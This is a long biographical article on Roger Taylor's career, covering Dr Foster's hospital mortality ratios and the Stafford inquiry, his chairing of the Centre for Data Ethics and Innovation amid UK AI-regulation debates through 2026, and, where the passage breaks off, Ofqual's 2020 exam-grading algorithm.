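# Roger Taylor: from financial journalism and Dr Foster to chairing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

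## From the Financial Times to Dr Foster: publishing hospital death rates

Roger Taylor is a British former journalist whose career has centred on measuring public services and publishing the results. He co-founded Dr Foster, the company that began publishing comparative death rates for English hospitals in 2001. He later chaired Ofqual, England's exams and qualifications regulator, including in summer 2020, when it had to grade pupils who had sat no exams. He was also the first chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the advisory body on data and AI that the UK government set up in 2018.

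| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Correspondent, *Financial Times* |
| 2000–2015 | Founder and director, Dr Foster |
| 2013–2014 | National professional adviser, Care Quality Commission (the regulator of health and social care in England) |
| 2014–2016 | Founder and chair, Open Public Services Network at the RSA |
| 2016–2018 | Data and digital consultant, Careers & Enterprise Company |
| December 2016 or January 2017 to December 2020 | Chair, Ofqual |
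| June or July 2018 to 2021 | Chair, CDEI |

Most of these dates come from the CV in *Meet the exams regulator who messed up his A levels* (2019), an interview with the education magazine Tes. The CV gives January 2017 as the date Taylor became chair of Ofqual. The government's official biography, *Roger Taylor*, gives December 2016 and notes that he already sat on Ofqual's board. It dates his CDEI appointment to July 2018, while other accounts give June. Taylor's CV dates the founding of Dr Foster to 2000, while Telstra (2015), the Australian telecoms company that later bought the firm, gives 1999.

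After Oxford and a short spell in advertising, Taylor joined the Consumers' Association, the charity behind the product-testing magazine *Which?*. He told Tes that he became interested there in the question "How do you measure stuff?" and in how to help people use the results. From 1995 he worked at the *Financial Times*, first on personal finance and then on business and technology, with a stint in California. He left in 2000 to apply the approach of *Which?* to hospitals.

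### How Dr Foster began

Brian Jarman, a general practitioner who had become a professor at Imperial College London, had been working with National Health Service (NHS) admission records since the late 1980s, at first to help divide money between hospitals. That work had already led to a measure of hospital deaths that adjusted for differences between patients. Jarman also sat on the panel of the inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where the death rate had been far higher than at comparable units and officials who had the evidence had done little with it.

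In June 1999 Jarman and colleagues published their analysis in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) without naming hospitals. By Jarman's account, he asked Frank Dobson, then health secretary, for permission to name them, and Dobson refused. When a television company wanted to use the research, a Department of Health press officer told it not to name any hospitals, because Jarman had received the data in confidence.

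Accounts differ on who approached whom. Chris Game, a lecturer at Birmingham University, wrote in 2013 that Jarman took his figures to two journalists, Tim Kelsey of the *Sunday Times* and Taylor. In evidence to a later public inquiry, Jarman said that Kelsey and Taylor approached him. The journalists arranged a meeting with the special adviser to Alan Milburn, Dobson's successor, and on 21 September 2000 the adviser wrote to Jarman that he could publish figures for named trusts, the NHS bodies that each run one or more hospitals.

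The first table appeared in a *Sunday Times* supplement in January 2001 under the name of a fictional doctor, Dr Foster. Game, who used it in a student assignment, recalls that University College London Hospitals had the lowest mortality ratio, at 68, and that Walsall (119) and Sandwell (117) were among the three highest. The supplement did not rank the hospitals, but readers quickly did. One doctor accused the publishers of acting like a terrorist organisation.

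From then on, two organisations shared the Dr Foster name. Jarman's research unit at Imperial calculated the ratios, and the company published them in an annual *Good Hospital Guide*. The company also paid for part of the unit's work and sold hospitals a monitoring tool that broke down their own figures by diagnosis.

### How the ratio works

The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) compares the deaths recorded at a hospital with the deaths expected for its mix of patients:

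HSMR = (recorded deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

The recorded deaths come from the files that hospitals send to the NHS, in which clerks give each patient's illness a code. The ratio covers 56 groups of diagnoses, which account for about 80% of deaths in hospital. For every patient in those groups, statisticians use national records to estimate the risk of dying, given the diagnosis and factors such as age, other illnesses, deprivation, and whether the patient came in as an emergency. A patient with a 2% risk adds 0.02 to the expected deaths. If the risks at one hospital add up to 800 and 920 patients die, the ratio is 920 ÷ 800 × 100 = 115, or 15% more deaths than expected.

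A hospital's ratio can differ from 100 by chance alone, and these differences tend to be larger for small hospitals. Dr Foster's guides classed a hospital as "high" only if its ratio fell outside limits that chance would breach about once in 500 times. For a hospital with 800 expected deaths, the upper limit is roughly 111, so a ratio of 115 would be classed as high. A hospital with 100 expected deaths would need a ratio above about 131.

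A ratio of 100 is only the national average. As Game points out, if every hospital were good, about half would still score above it. When other hospitals improve, the statisticians reset the baseline, and a hospital that has not changed sees its ratio rise.

The ratio can also change while the care stays the same, most directly through coding. If clerks record more patients as receiving palliative care, the model assigns those patients a higher risk of death. Expected deaths might rise from 800 to 860, and the same 920 deaths would then produce a ratio of 107. Hospices also affect the ratio because the HSMR counts only deaths inside the hospital. If 40 of the 920 patients had gone to a local hospice to die, and expected deaths were still 800, the ratio would be 110. The HSMR also leaves out a patient who goes home and dies a week later. Since 2011, an official alternative, the summary hospital-level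 mortality indicator (SHMI), has covered all diagnoses and counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The two ratios are usually close, though in the 2012 figures that Game quotes, Birmingham's main hospital trust had an HSMR of 112 and a SHMI of 105.

### Should anyone publish an imperfect measure?

Taylor never claimed that the ratio was exact. He told the public inquiry into Stafford Hospital in 2011 that in clinical care "there are no perfect measures", and that a useful measure of safety helps to find the risk of something being wrong. A local blogger who attended the hearing recorded these remarks in *Dr Foster Intelligence* (2011). Taylor argued for publishing the ratio on the grounds that hospitals respond differently to a figure once outsiders can see it, that open argument is the only way to improve the method, and that the public know such figures are rough and make allowances.

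In a BMJ blog post, *Roger Taylor on how to use data to improve healthcare*, Taylor (2013) told managers not to wait for proof before responding to rough figures, because "that point will never arrive", as someone can always construct a story that explains the numbers away. He also told them not to let careers depend on a single metric, because people will then manage the metric and neglect what it measures.

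That second piece of advice is somewhat at odds with his own company's practice. Printing hospital death rates in a newspaper increases the pressure on every chief executive on the list, whatever caveats come with the figures. The company's 2007 guide had also called the ratios an effective way to compare "clinical performance, safety and quality", a larger claim than the one Taylor made to the inquiry. Dr Foster returned to the problem in an April 2015 report. According to Digital Health's *Dr Foster focuses on data quality* (2015), the company accepted that performance management needs both honest reporting and real consequences for failure, and that those consequences may discourage honest reporting.

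Critics had objected from the start. The King's Fund (2009), a health think tank, argued that there is no such thing as a "good" hospital because a hospital that does well in one service may do badly in another, and that a composite score therefore does little to help patients choose. Bruce Keogh, medical director of the NHS in England, favoured publication but disliked league tables. In 2013 he said that turning the ratios into counts of avoidable deaths was "clinically meaningless and academically reckless".

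Nick Black, a professor of health services research at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, went further and advised the public to ignore the figures, speaking on the BBC radio programme *File on Four* in March 2014. That September he debated Taylor at a conference, where Taylor defended the ratios as "incredibly useful", as Coombes reported in *Experts disagree about usefulness of hospital mortality data* (2014).

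Black and his colleagues then tested the ratio against doctors' judgement of individual deaths. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) selected 34 English trusts from across the range of HSMRs and drew 100 deaths at random from each. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the case notes and judged whether better care would probably have prevented each death, meaning a likelihood above 50%. They judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) avoidable by that standard. An increase in HSMR from 105 to 115 was associated with a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of avoidable deaths, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.2 to 0.7, included zero.

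If 3.6% of the 920 deaths in the worked example above are avoidable, that is 33 deaths. Doubling them would add about four points to the hospital's ratio, half as much as the palliative care codes changed it.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Hogan and colleagues acknowledge. When two doctors read the same notes, they agreed only moderately (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers could also have looked up a trust's ratio beforehand, which would have inflated any link. The researchers set 0.5 as the smallest effect that would matter clinically, and their confidence interval extends past it, so they did not quite rule out a link that large, though a strong one looks very unlikely.

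Taylor and Paul Aylin, co-director of the Imperial unit, had answered this criticism the year before. Their best argument was that case notes cannot show which deaths a delay in treatment caused. Heart attack patients are more likely to die the longer they wait for treatment, they wrote, but no set delay makes a death avoidable. If a slow hospital raises the risk of death for 100 such patients from 10% to 15%, five more people die. A reviewer cannot tell from the notes which five, but the ratio of recorded to expected deaths reflects the increase. Taylor and Aylin wanted to keep both case note reviews and the ratio. Aylin acknowledged that people had reason to worry about relying too much on one indicator, Wong reported in *Researchers respond to criticism of hospital mortality data*.

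Taylor and Aylin also conceded that the public "do not act on mortality rates", even where doing so would have got them better care. Dr Foster had begun as a consumer guide, but if patients were not using it to choose hospitals, any good the figures did had to come from pressure on the hospitals themselves.

Other researchers supported parts of each side's argument. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that case-note reviews were no better suited to ranking hospitals than the ratios they were meant to replace. Three academics quoted in the University of York's *The death of death rates?* (2015) agreed with Black, but predicted that NHS managers would keep relying on the ratio because it had flagged Stafford.

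Narrower uses of the same data have fared better. Even Hogan and colleagues would keep mortality ratios for conditions with many deaths and good clinical records. Imperial College reported to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, that 70% of its monitoring system's alerts had led to the discovery of real problems in care. Imperial was assessing its own work, but the figure is consistent with the fact that a problem in one diagnosis group shows up far more clearly in that group's death rate than in the whole hospital's.

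### Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, had a mortality ratio above 100 in every year from 1997/98 to 2007/08, according to figures that Jarman supplied to investigators. Over the twelve years from 1996, 9,885 of its patients with the diagnoses covered died, compared with 8,688 expected. The trust bought Dr Foster's monitoring tool in February 2006. Staff opened it 52 times that March, while the company was training them, and about eight times a month after that.

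Early in 2007 the tool gave the trust a ratio of 114, and a Dr Foster representative told managers she understood the trust was not among the ten highest. On 24 April the *Daily Telegraph* printed the new guide, which put the trust at 127, the fourth highest in the country. The company had reset the national baseline and revised its model. Taylor later explained that the revised model was more accurate where coding was good but could penalise a trust whose coding was poor.

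Within a week the trust's managers had attributed the result to coding. They had some grounds for this, since patients admitted with fainting were dying at three times the expected rate and those with abdominal pain at twice the expected rate, and both are vague labels that may hide a graver illness. The managers planned to recheck the codes of every patient who had died that year, and they barred clerks from using those two labels at discharge. In their minutes from the period, they discussed coding at length and hardly mentioned whether patients were getting proper care. An analyst at the Healthcare Commission, then the NHS inspectorate, later pointed out that these patients were dying of something, whatever their codes.

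The regional health authority reacted similarly. Its hospitals had six of the ten highest ratios in the guide, which implied some 2,000 more deaths a year than expected. It commissioned a study from two Birmingham University researchers, Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed, who had argued in 2004 that outsiders should not judge hospitals by outcome tables. Their interim report attributed about 30% of the variation in ratios to coding and found no systematic link between the ratios and quality of care, but they never completed the planned review of case notes.

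Meanwhile, the Healthcare Commission was receiving alerts about particular diagnoses at Stafford, some from the Imperial unit and some from its own analysts. In January 2008, nine months after the guide came out, the commission asked the trust for the information it needed to decide whether to investigate. Its investigators later found seriously deficient care, especially in the emergency department and on certain wards.

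The barrister Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry that reported in 2013, declined to settle the statisticians' dispute and concluded that it had drawn attention away from patients. He observed that the owner of a nuclear plant who hears of a possible radiation leak inspects the plant before attacking the informant's credibility. He thought a high mortality ratio should prompt an urgent look at care, but that it could not be converted into a number of avoidable deaths, and that a low ratio gave little assurance that care was good.

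His reason for distrusting low ratios also came from Stafford. Between 2007/08 and 2008/09, the number of cases the trust's clerks recorded with a broken hip as the main diagnosis fell by 70%, and the ratio for that group fell from 259 to 93. Jarman suspected manipulation of the codes. Francis found no proof of dishonesty but found that gaming was possible, and he called for independent audits of hospital data. According to *Dr Foster Intelligence*, Taylor agreed at the hearing that the data needed better checks. The company could tell whether a hospital's records were complete and on time, but not whether its clerks were using the codes wrongly.

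Newspapers nonetheless reported that 400 to 1,200 people had died needlessly at Stafford. Taylor told Francis that nobody should ever have used those figures, and Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* similarly concluded that the range tells us very little about what happened there.

Francis credited Dr Foster with filling a gap that the state had left, but he faulted the company for giving trusts too little warning of the new baseline, not making its method clear enough for others to repeat, and being too timid in telling Stafford's managers to look beyond coding. Taylor countered that a private company had no standing to press the point. Had it demanded an account from the health authority, he said, officials would have replied, "Who are you to ask us these questions?" That is a fair answer, but it exposes a limit in his case for publication. Publishing the guide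 in April 2007 raised the right question publicly, and it took a body with legal powers to get an answer.

### Owners and buyers

Francis also raised the company's business model. Dr Foster published ratings that could embarrass hospitals and sold the same hospitals early access to their figures. *Dr Foster Intelligence* puts the price at £35,000 a year. Francis found that this had not affected what the company published, but it did not help hospitals trust the company.

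In February 2006 the NHS Information Centre, the Department of Health's statistics body, paid £12 million for 50% of a new joint venture, Dr Foster Intelligence, which took over nearly all of Dr Foster's work. Officials wanted the company's skill in presenting data to managers. According to the National Audit Office's *Dr Foster Intelligence* (2007), the department's advisers had valued the whole of Dr Foster at £10 million to £15 million. The price for half of the new company included a "strategic premium" of £2.5 million to £4 million. Of the £12 million, £7.6 million went to a holding company made up mainly of existing shareholders, and the rest stayed in the venture as working capital. Officials held no tender and spoke to no other company, although the auditors found firms in Britain and elsewhere in Europe that did similar work.

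A whistleblower had alerted the auditors in October 2005, and they wrote to the Information Centre to urge more openness before it signed the deal. The Centre's board discussed the letter and went ahead. The National Audit Office criticised the public side of the deal and gave no opinion on Dr Foster's conduct.

In July 2007, Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fortieth Report* concluded that the Information Centre could not show it had paid the best price, because it had not held a competition, and that it had never specified what services it should get for the money. Advisers' fees had grown from an estimated £284,000 to at least £1.75 million. The venture lost £2.8 million in its first year, although its backers had expected a small profit.

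Telstra's health division bought Dr Foster in March 2015. Digital Health's *Dr Foster bought by Oz telecoms firm* (2015) cited an Australian press estimate that the price was £20 million to £25 million. HSJ, the health managers' magazine, understood that the department got back only its original £12 million. After nine years of inflation, that would be a loss. Taylor, who left that year according to his CV, said the sale would give Dr Foster "global reach".

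The *Good Hospital Guide* ended after the takeover. Patient Safety Learning's *Wanted* (2024) summarises an article by the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, who found that nobody had produced anything like it since. Hospitals kept buying Dr Foster's analysis. In December 2025 Telstra Health (2025) announced that it had sold Dr Foster to Dorson Transform, a company led by the former health secretary Stephen Dorrell.

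## Chairing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018–2021

In 2018 Taylor took a government post as chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which could advise ministers but had no power to compel anyone to act. He had faced much the same limit at Dr Foster, a private company that could not make anyone explain the alarming figures it published.

The chancellor confirmed the plan for the centre in the 2017 Autumn Budget, according to the Royal Statistical Society (RSS). Ministers placed it inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The centre was to look for gaps in how the country governed data and AI, set out good practice, and tell the government where policy or regulation needed to change. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2018), which regulates data protection, welcomed the assurance that the centre would not itself be a regulator.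 The British Academy and the Royal Society jointly backed a centre with a basis in law but no regulatory power.

That November the digital secretary, Jeremy Wright, appointed eleven board members, listed in the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). They included Edwina Dunn, founder of the customer data firm Dunnhumby; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller; the fertility expert Robert Winston; Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford; and former heads of two regulators. Taylor told Computer Weekly in the interview *Roger Taylor, chair, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) that if the centre had to have one objective, it was to make people feel that AI was not something "just going to be done to them".

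Taylor explained his plans for the Centre to MPs on 5 February 2019, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). The Centre had £2.5 million for its first 12 months, and one MP understood the total to be £9 million over three years. Taylor worked there two or three days a week and at Ofqual one or two. He thought it over-optimistic to expect such a budget to change public awareness of AI, and he warned regulators not to expect a "hit team" whenever they had trouble with AI.

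### The argument for sector regulators

Taylor wanted Britain to govern AI mainly through its sector regulators, the public bodies that each oversee one field, such as finance or medicines, whatever technology people use in it. He gave part of the argument to the MPs and part in a farewell post two years later, *Reflections from Roger Taylor, outgoing Chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). Put together, it runs like this:

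1. AI is a general-purpose technology, which banks, hospitals, police forces and carmakers will all use.
2. The harm it can do depends on where they use it. Self-driving cars raise different problems from systems that recommend videos or read medical scans.
3. Whoever answers for a field must answer for all of it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for finance "whether it is done by humans or machines".
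4. The government therefore cannot cut out the part of each regulator's job that concerns machines and give it to somebody else.
5. Some problems, such as bias, recur across fields, and some regulators understand them better than others. A central body should look across all the fields, find the weak spots and press for stronger regulators where they are needed, without replacing them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about responsibility, which is a good one. If a separate AI regulator took over when a bank replaced its loan officers with a model, the standard for refusing a loan fairly might change merely because the bank had changed how it makes decisions. A bank that disliked one regulator could also move to the other by buying different software.

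But the argument also depends on every field having a regulator able to do the job, which the CDEI's own work gave reason to doubt. Its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) covered finance, policing, recruitment and local government. The centre found the clearest regulation in finance, where the FCA was already studying how firms used AI.

In policing, the Centre found very few predictive tools in use. Several organisations had some part in overseeing them, but there was "no single body fully empowered or resourced to take ownership". Taylor had told the MPs that police forces must themselves be able to show that a system is accurate and unbiased and has public support, which leaves open who checks. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live facial recognition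 software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no evidence that it was. The ruling supports Taylor's view that old laws can govern new technology, but it came only after the force had run its trial.

Recruitment is a harder case for Taylor's view that sector regulators should take the lead, because nobody regulates hiring as the FCA regulates finance. He told the MPs that employers were already using AI widely to sort CVs, with less scrutiny than similar tools got in criminal justice. The CDEI directed its advice to two existing bodies that cover the whole economy, which still avoided creating a new AI regulator. It asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, to update its guidance on hiring, and asked the ICO to find out why employers were not consistently applying the guidance they already had.

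### What the MPs doubted

Darren Jones, a Labour member of the committee, asked what powers the centre would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. "None," Taylor replied, apart from the power to say publicly that it had a concern it had not been able to look into. He hoped to make the centre useful enough that departments would want it involved, and he preferred to test that for a year before asking for more powers. If that approach failed, he thought the natural next step would be a power to request information, and perhaps later a duty on regulators to respond to recommendations. At the time, only the secretary of state had to respond to them.

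The Conservative MP Vicky Ford asked Taylor what difference a basis in law would make. The UK government had called one "critical" to the centre's long-term independence and authority in its June 2018 consultation, and in its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation government response to consultation* (2018) it still intended to legislate at the earliest appropriate opportunity. Taylor hoped this would happen in early 2020. He agreed that independence belonged in law, but said that in practice it would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board was going to act independently anyway. This was his least convincing answer, because it made the centre's independence depend on board members chosen by ministers.

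Jones also thought the centre belonged in the Cabinet Office, which works across government, and recalled that the Government Digital Service had struggled to tell other departments what to do. Taylor had met no such difficulty so far. Bill Grant, another MP, suggested that Taylor was "at the mercy of DCMS" for money. Taylor confirmed that the budget came through the department and said the centre would need a larger one to cover everything the public might reasonably expect of it. He added that he would be nervous if ministers tied its money too tightly to particular projects.

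The most practical objection concerned access to suppliers' products. Jones described an ethics review of a police force's predictive software in which so much of the documentation had been blacked out as commercially sensitive that the reviewers could conclude almost nothing. Taylor thought the centre needed to work with regulators that could demand the full text. He was already working with the ICO, still informally, and planned written agreements with the main regulators. He also accepted that it was hard to see how the public could reasonably trust a system if its operators would not share enough information about it. The centre could therefore examine an unwilling supplier's product only if another body had the legal power to demand access and chose to use it.

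### One law for AI instead?

In his farewell, Taylor acknowledged that by 2021 support had grown in many countries for "new overarching laws and new regulators for AI", with the EU in the lead. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act that April. The act also takes account of where people use AI, treating many recruitment and police systems as high-risk and leaving most other software alone. But it sets duties for every field, including those with no strong regulator, and places many of these duties on the company that builds a system as well as on the organisation that uses it.

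That is an advantage exactly where Taylor's model is weak. If one company sells the same CV-sorting tool to a thousand employers, it makes more sense to check the tool once, at the source, than to ask each employer to check it. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, makes a similar case in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). It wants a law that covers the whole supply chain and a single AI regulator with power to enforce it.

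Taylor still believed in 2021 that the UK model was right, but admitted that its supporters had yet to show that it worked. The model would need safe ways to share data, standards for auditing AI systems, competent sector regulators and internationally agreed norms, and the UK was short of at least the first two. Both sides also tend to exaggerate the choice, since Parliament could put duties on suppliers in a single law and leave the FCA and its counterparts to enforce them. This would be consistent with his point about responsibility and fill most of the gaps.

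### The two reviews

Taylor told the MPs that the centre dealt with the short to medium term, where he saw either a real risk of harm or a benefit that people were missing, and was "not focused on the very long-term issues". He emphasised the missed benefits. His main example was health data, which the NHS wasn't using as fully as it could because of uncertainty about the ethics of sharing it. He also cautioned against assuming that a lot of harm was already happening just because organisations had adopted AI before anyone had good checks for bias. He said the older forms of governance still applied.

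Both of the centre's large reviews kept to this range. For *Online targeting*, published in February 2020, the centre studied the systems that choose which adverts, posts and videos each person sees. It commissioned a survey of existing research, called for evidence, held public discussions around the UK, interviewed platforms and examined the powers of eight regulators. Most people it heard from wanted more control over targeting rather than an end to it, and they worried about its effect on vulnerable people. The centre concluded that existing law and self-regulation could not meet those expectations.

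The Centre asked for the planned online harms regulator to have strong powers to investigate platforms, including the power to send in independent experts to examine their data. It did not propose banning any kind of targeting. The proposal fits Taylor's model better than it may seem to, because the regulator would oversee online platforms as a field, whether or not they used AI.

The pandemic delayed publication of the bias review until November 2020. The centre drew on a survey of research, interviews with finance and recruitment companies, opinion polls, and commissioned studies of police data analysis and of technical methods for reducing bias. It found clear evidence that algorithms can entrench old biases or introduce new ones, but much less evidence on whether they are more biased than the people they replace. It also found that many organisations did not collect the data on race,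 sex or disability needed to detect bias, some because they wrongly believed that data protection law forbade it.

The most demanding of its 17 recommendations was to require public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain why they used the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the decision and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The centre saw no need "at this stage" for a new specialised regulator or primary legislation on bias, though it expected that Parliament would eventually have to revisit the law.

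In July 2021, the UK government replied to the review on bias in *Appendix A* and to the review on targeting in *Appendix B*.

| What the CDEI asked for | What the government did or promised by July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Regulatory oversight of online targeting, with a code of practice | The draft Online Safety Bill put Ofcom in charge of how platforms manage harm from recommendation systems, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover, but did not promise a separate code on targeting |
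| The same oversight for advertising | The bill left advertising out, and ministers began a separate review of it |
| A power to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to data | Ofcom would report on researchers' access and could issue guidance |
| Compulsory public archives of political, job, credit and housing adverts, and of adverts for age-restricted products | Ministers welcomed the archives that some platforms already kept of political adverts |
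| A mandatory transparency duty for public-sector algorithms | Officials would pilot transparency measures with the CDEI |

In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Oliver Dowden, by then the culture secretary, wrote that the targeting review had done much to inform policy on online safety. A minister's thank-you letter is weak evidence of influence, and officials were already drafting that policy during the review. The government seems to have accepted the CDEI's advice most readily where its own policy was already moving in the same direction.

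The transparency pilot produced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government published in November 2021. It is a common format in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool and how it uses it. The standard was voluntary at first, and a member of the CDEI's later board said in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* (2023) that central government made little use of it. Ministers made the records a requirement for central departments in February 2024, but this was a matter of policy, and Parliament has not created the legal duty that the word "mandatory" suggested in 2020.

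### The 2021 farewell

Taylor's term ended in the last week of June 2021. In his farewell he praised the centre's reviews and its practical work with police forces and recruiters, but wrote that "we have lost ground over recent years". In 2019 the UK had set out to lead the global debate on managing AI. Since then the pandemic, Brexit and a change of government had occupied ministers, while the EU's approach had won supporters. He also left the next board four pieces of advice.

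He began with "The delivery is the policy". For example, a government can announce that it favours data trusts (arrangements for organisations to share data safely), but the announcement is worth little until somebody has one working in a particular setting.

He then argued that good governance helps innovation. AI, he wrote, is "like a drug, not like a bicycle". A buyer can test a bicycle by riding it, but a patient who feels better after taking a pill cannot tell whether the pill was the cause. The buyer of an AI system is in the same position without a great deal of data, so agreed standards of evidence help good products to beat "snake oil". The same reasoning had led him from *Which?* to hospital death rates. The comparison supports his case for standards, but it also supports the other side, because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine. Taylor could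 answer that the medicines regulator is itself a sector regulator.

The next item was "Make people happy". The CDEI's surveys during the pandemic showed that most people wanted the government to use data to address their concerns, but only 8 per cent believed its use of data about them benefited them directly. Taylor blamed this for what the centre called "tenuous trust", in which people are willing to let the government use data only until somebody raises a concern. He thought officials tended to start with the problems that seemed most pressing to them, such as predicting crime or which children are at risk, which are also among the most contentious. He wanted them to show people the benefits first, by helping them find a job or training course or manage a pension.

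The 8 per cent figure measures what people believe. Some of them may have benefited without noticing, but that would not weaken Taylor's point about trust. The drawback of his advice is that convenient services may earn goodwill, but decisions in policing and child protection, where mistakes do the most damage, would still need governing. Taylor said that using AI there was "not wrong in principle".

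Finally, he asked for national priorities. One department led work on people's right to move their data between companies, another on bodies that manage data for others, and a third team on digital identity, with little coordination between them. He preferred Singapore's practice of choosing a few areas and directing rules, data, grants and government purchasing towards them. In 2019 he had told Jones that he saw no difficulty in working from inside DCMS, but his later advice suggests that Jones was right to worry about it.

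### What became of the CDEI

The centre never gained its basis in law. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's minutes for January 2021, some board members argued that becoming a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, would give it permanence and authority. In a survey, people it dealt with had said they valued its work but were unsure of its status. On 10 September 2021, ten weeks after Taylor left, the government said in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), that it had no plans to legislate and that the centre would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS. The centre's main job would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. Taylor had asked for more delivery, but he had also told the MPs that an independent adviser must be able to criticise the government.

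A new board lasted two years. It met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later, according to a note on its minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The government made no public announcement. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, told The Record that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. The Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on Taylor's board, asked about it in the House of Lords. The minister replied that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the centre would draw on a broader pool of experts (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). The reply was accurate, but ministers had chosen not to appoint new members.

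A former senior official told The Record that the centre had by then worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". They had turned their attention to the most advanced AI models and to a new Frontier AI Taskforce with a £100 million budget. A basis in law would have made it much harder to close the CDEI quietly, though it would not have guaranteed the centre's survival or funding.

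On 6 February 2024 the UK government (2024) renamed what was left of the Centre as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit closed a year later. According to its *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its work on public-sector AI and algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service, its work on checking private-sector AI went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its research on public attitudes went to a digital inclusion team.

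### The sector-based approach in 2026

Britain kept this approach after the centre closed. It still has no single AI law and relies on existing legislation and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" this would always be enough, Business Quarter reported in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

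Most of the pressure now comes from models far more capable than the CV sorters and police tools that Taylor had in mind. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Liam Byrne's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model before release or to halt its use. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but only with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Taylor had reasoned that because AI has many uses, each field should govern its own. The committee draws a different conclusion from the same fact, because a model that can serve almost any purpose may be dangerous before any field has adopted it.

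Ministers have so far kept the sector-based approach. They want international agreement on safeguards before any dedicated law at home, and hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory outside testing before release. Reynolds mainly argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

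In October the government also sought some legal powers by another route, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. It proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Taylor had thought in 2019 that the CDEI might eventually need legal powers, the first being a power to obtain information.

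## Chairing Ofqual and the 2020 exam grading algorithm

Taylor sat on Ofqual's board before becoming its chair. Unlike the CDEI, where he could only advise, Ofqual had legal powers, and in 2020 it used an algorithm to grade a whole year group.

Ofqual regulates the exam boards that set and mark England's GCSEs, taken at 16, and A-levels, which are taken at 18 and are the main route into university. The two statutory objectives that mattered most in 2020 were to keep the standard of a grade consistent from year to year and to promote public confidence in qualifications. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Ofqual's chief regulator acknowledged that these objectives sometimes conflict, because holding the standard can produce results that the public finds unpalatable. Ofqual's job is then to explain those results.

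In 2020, Taylor led Ofqual's board as chair, Sally Collier ran the organisation as chief regulator, and Gavin Williamson set policy as education secretary. Taylor told MPs on 2 September that Ofqual had to carry out that policy unless it directly contradicted its own statutory duties (Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020).

### From cancelled exams to teachers' grades

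On 16 March 2020 Ofqual advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. A third option was to adjust teachers' estimates statistically, but Ofqual warned that doing this fairly for every student would be "challenging, if not impossible". Two days later the government cancelled the exams. According to Taylor, Williamson chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual again. He issued a formal direction on 31 March, and his department wanted the spread of grades to be similar to earlier years. Students unhappy with their results could sit exams in the autumn.

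Few people objected at first, and 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with its aims for the adjustment. But schools stayed shut for longer than expected and nobody arranged for universities to admit students late, so by July the autumn exams no longer offered much of a second chance.

A-level results came out on 13 August. Ofqual's model had lowered nearly 40 per cent of them from the teachers' estimates, and students protested in the streets. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades. Williamson had responded by promising English students an appeal based on their mock exams, against advice from Taylor, who thought few students had sat a full set of mocks under proper conditions.

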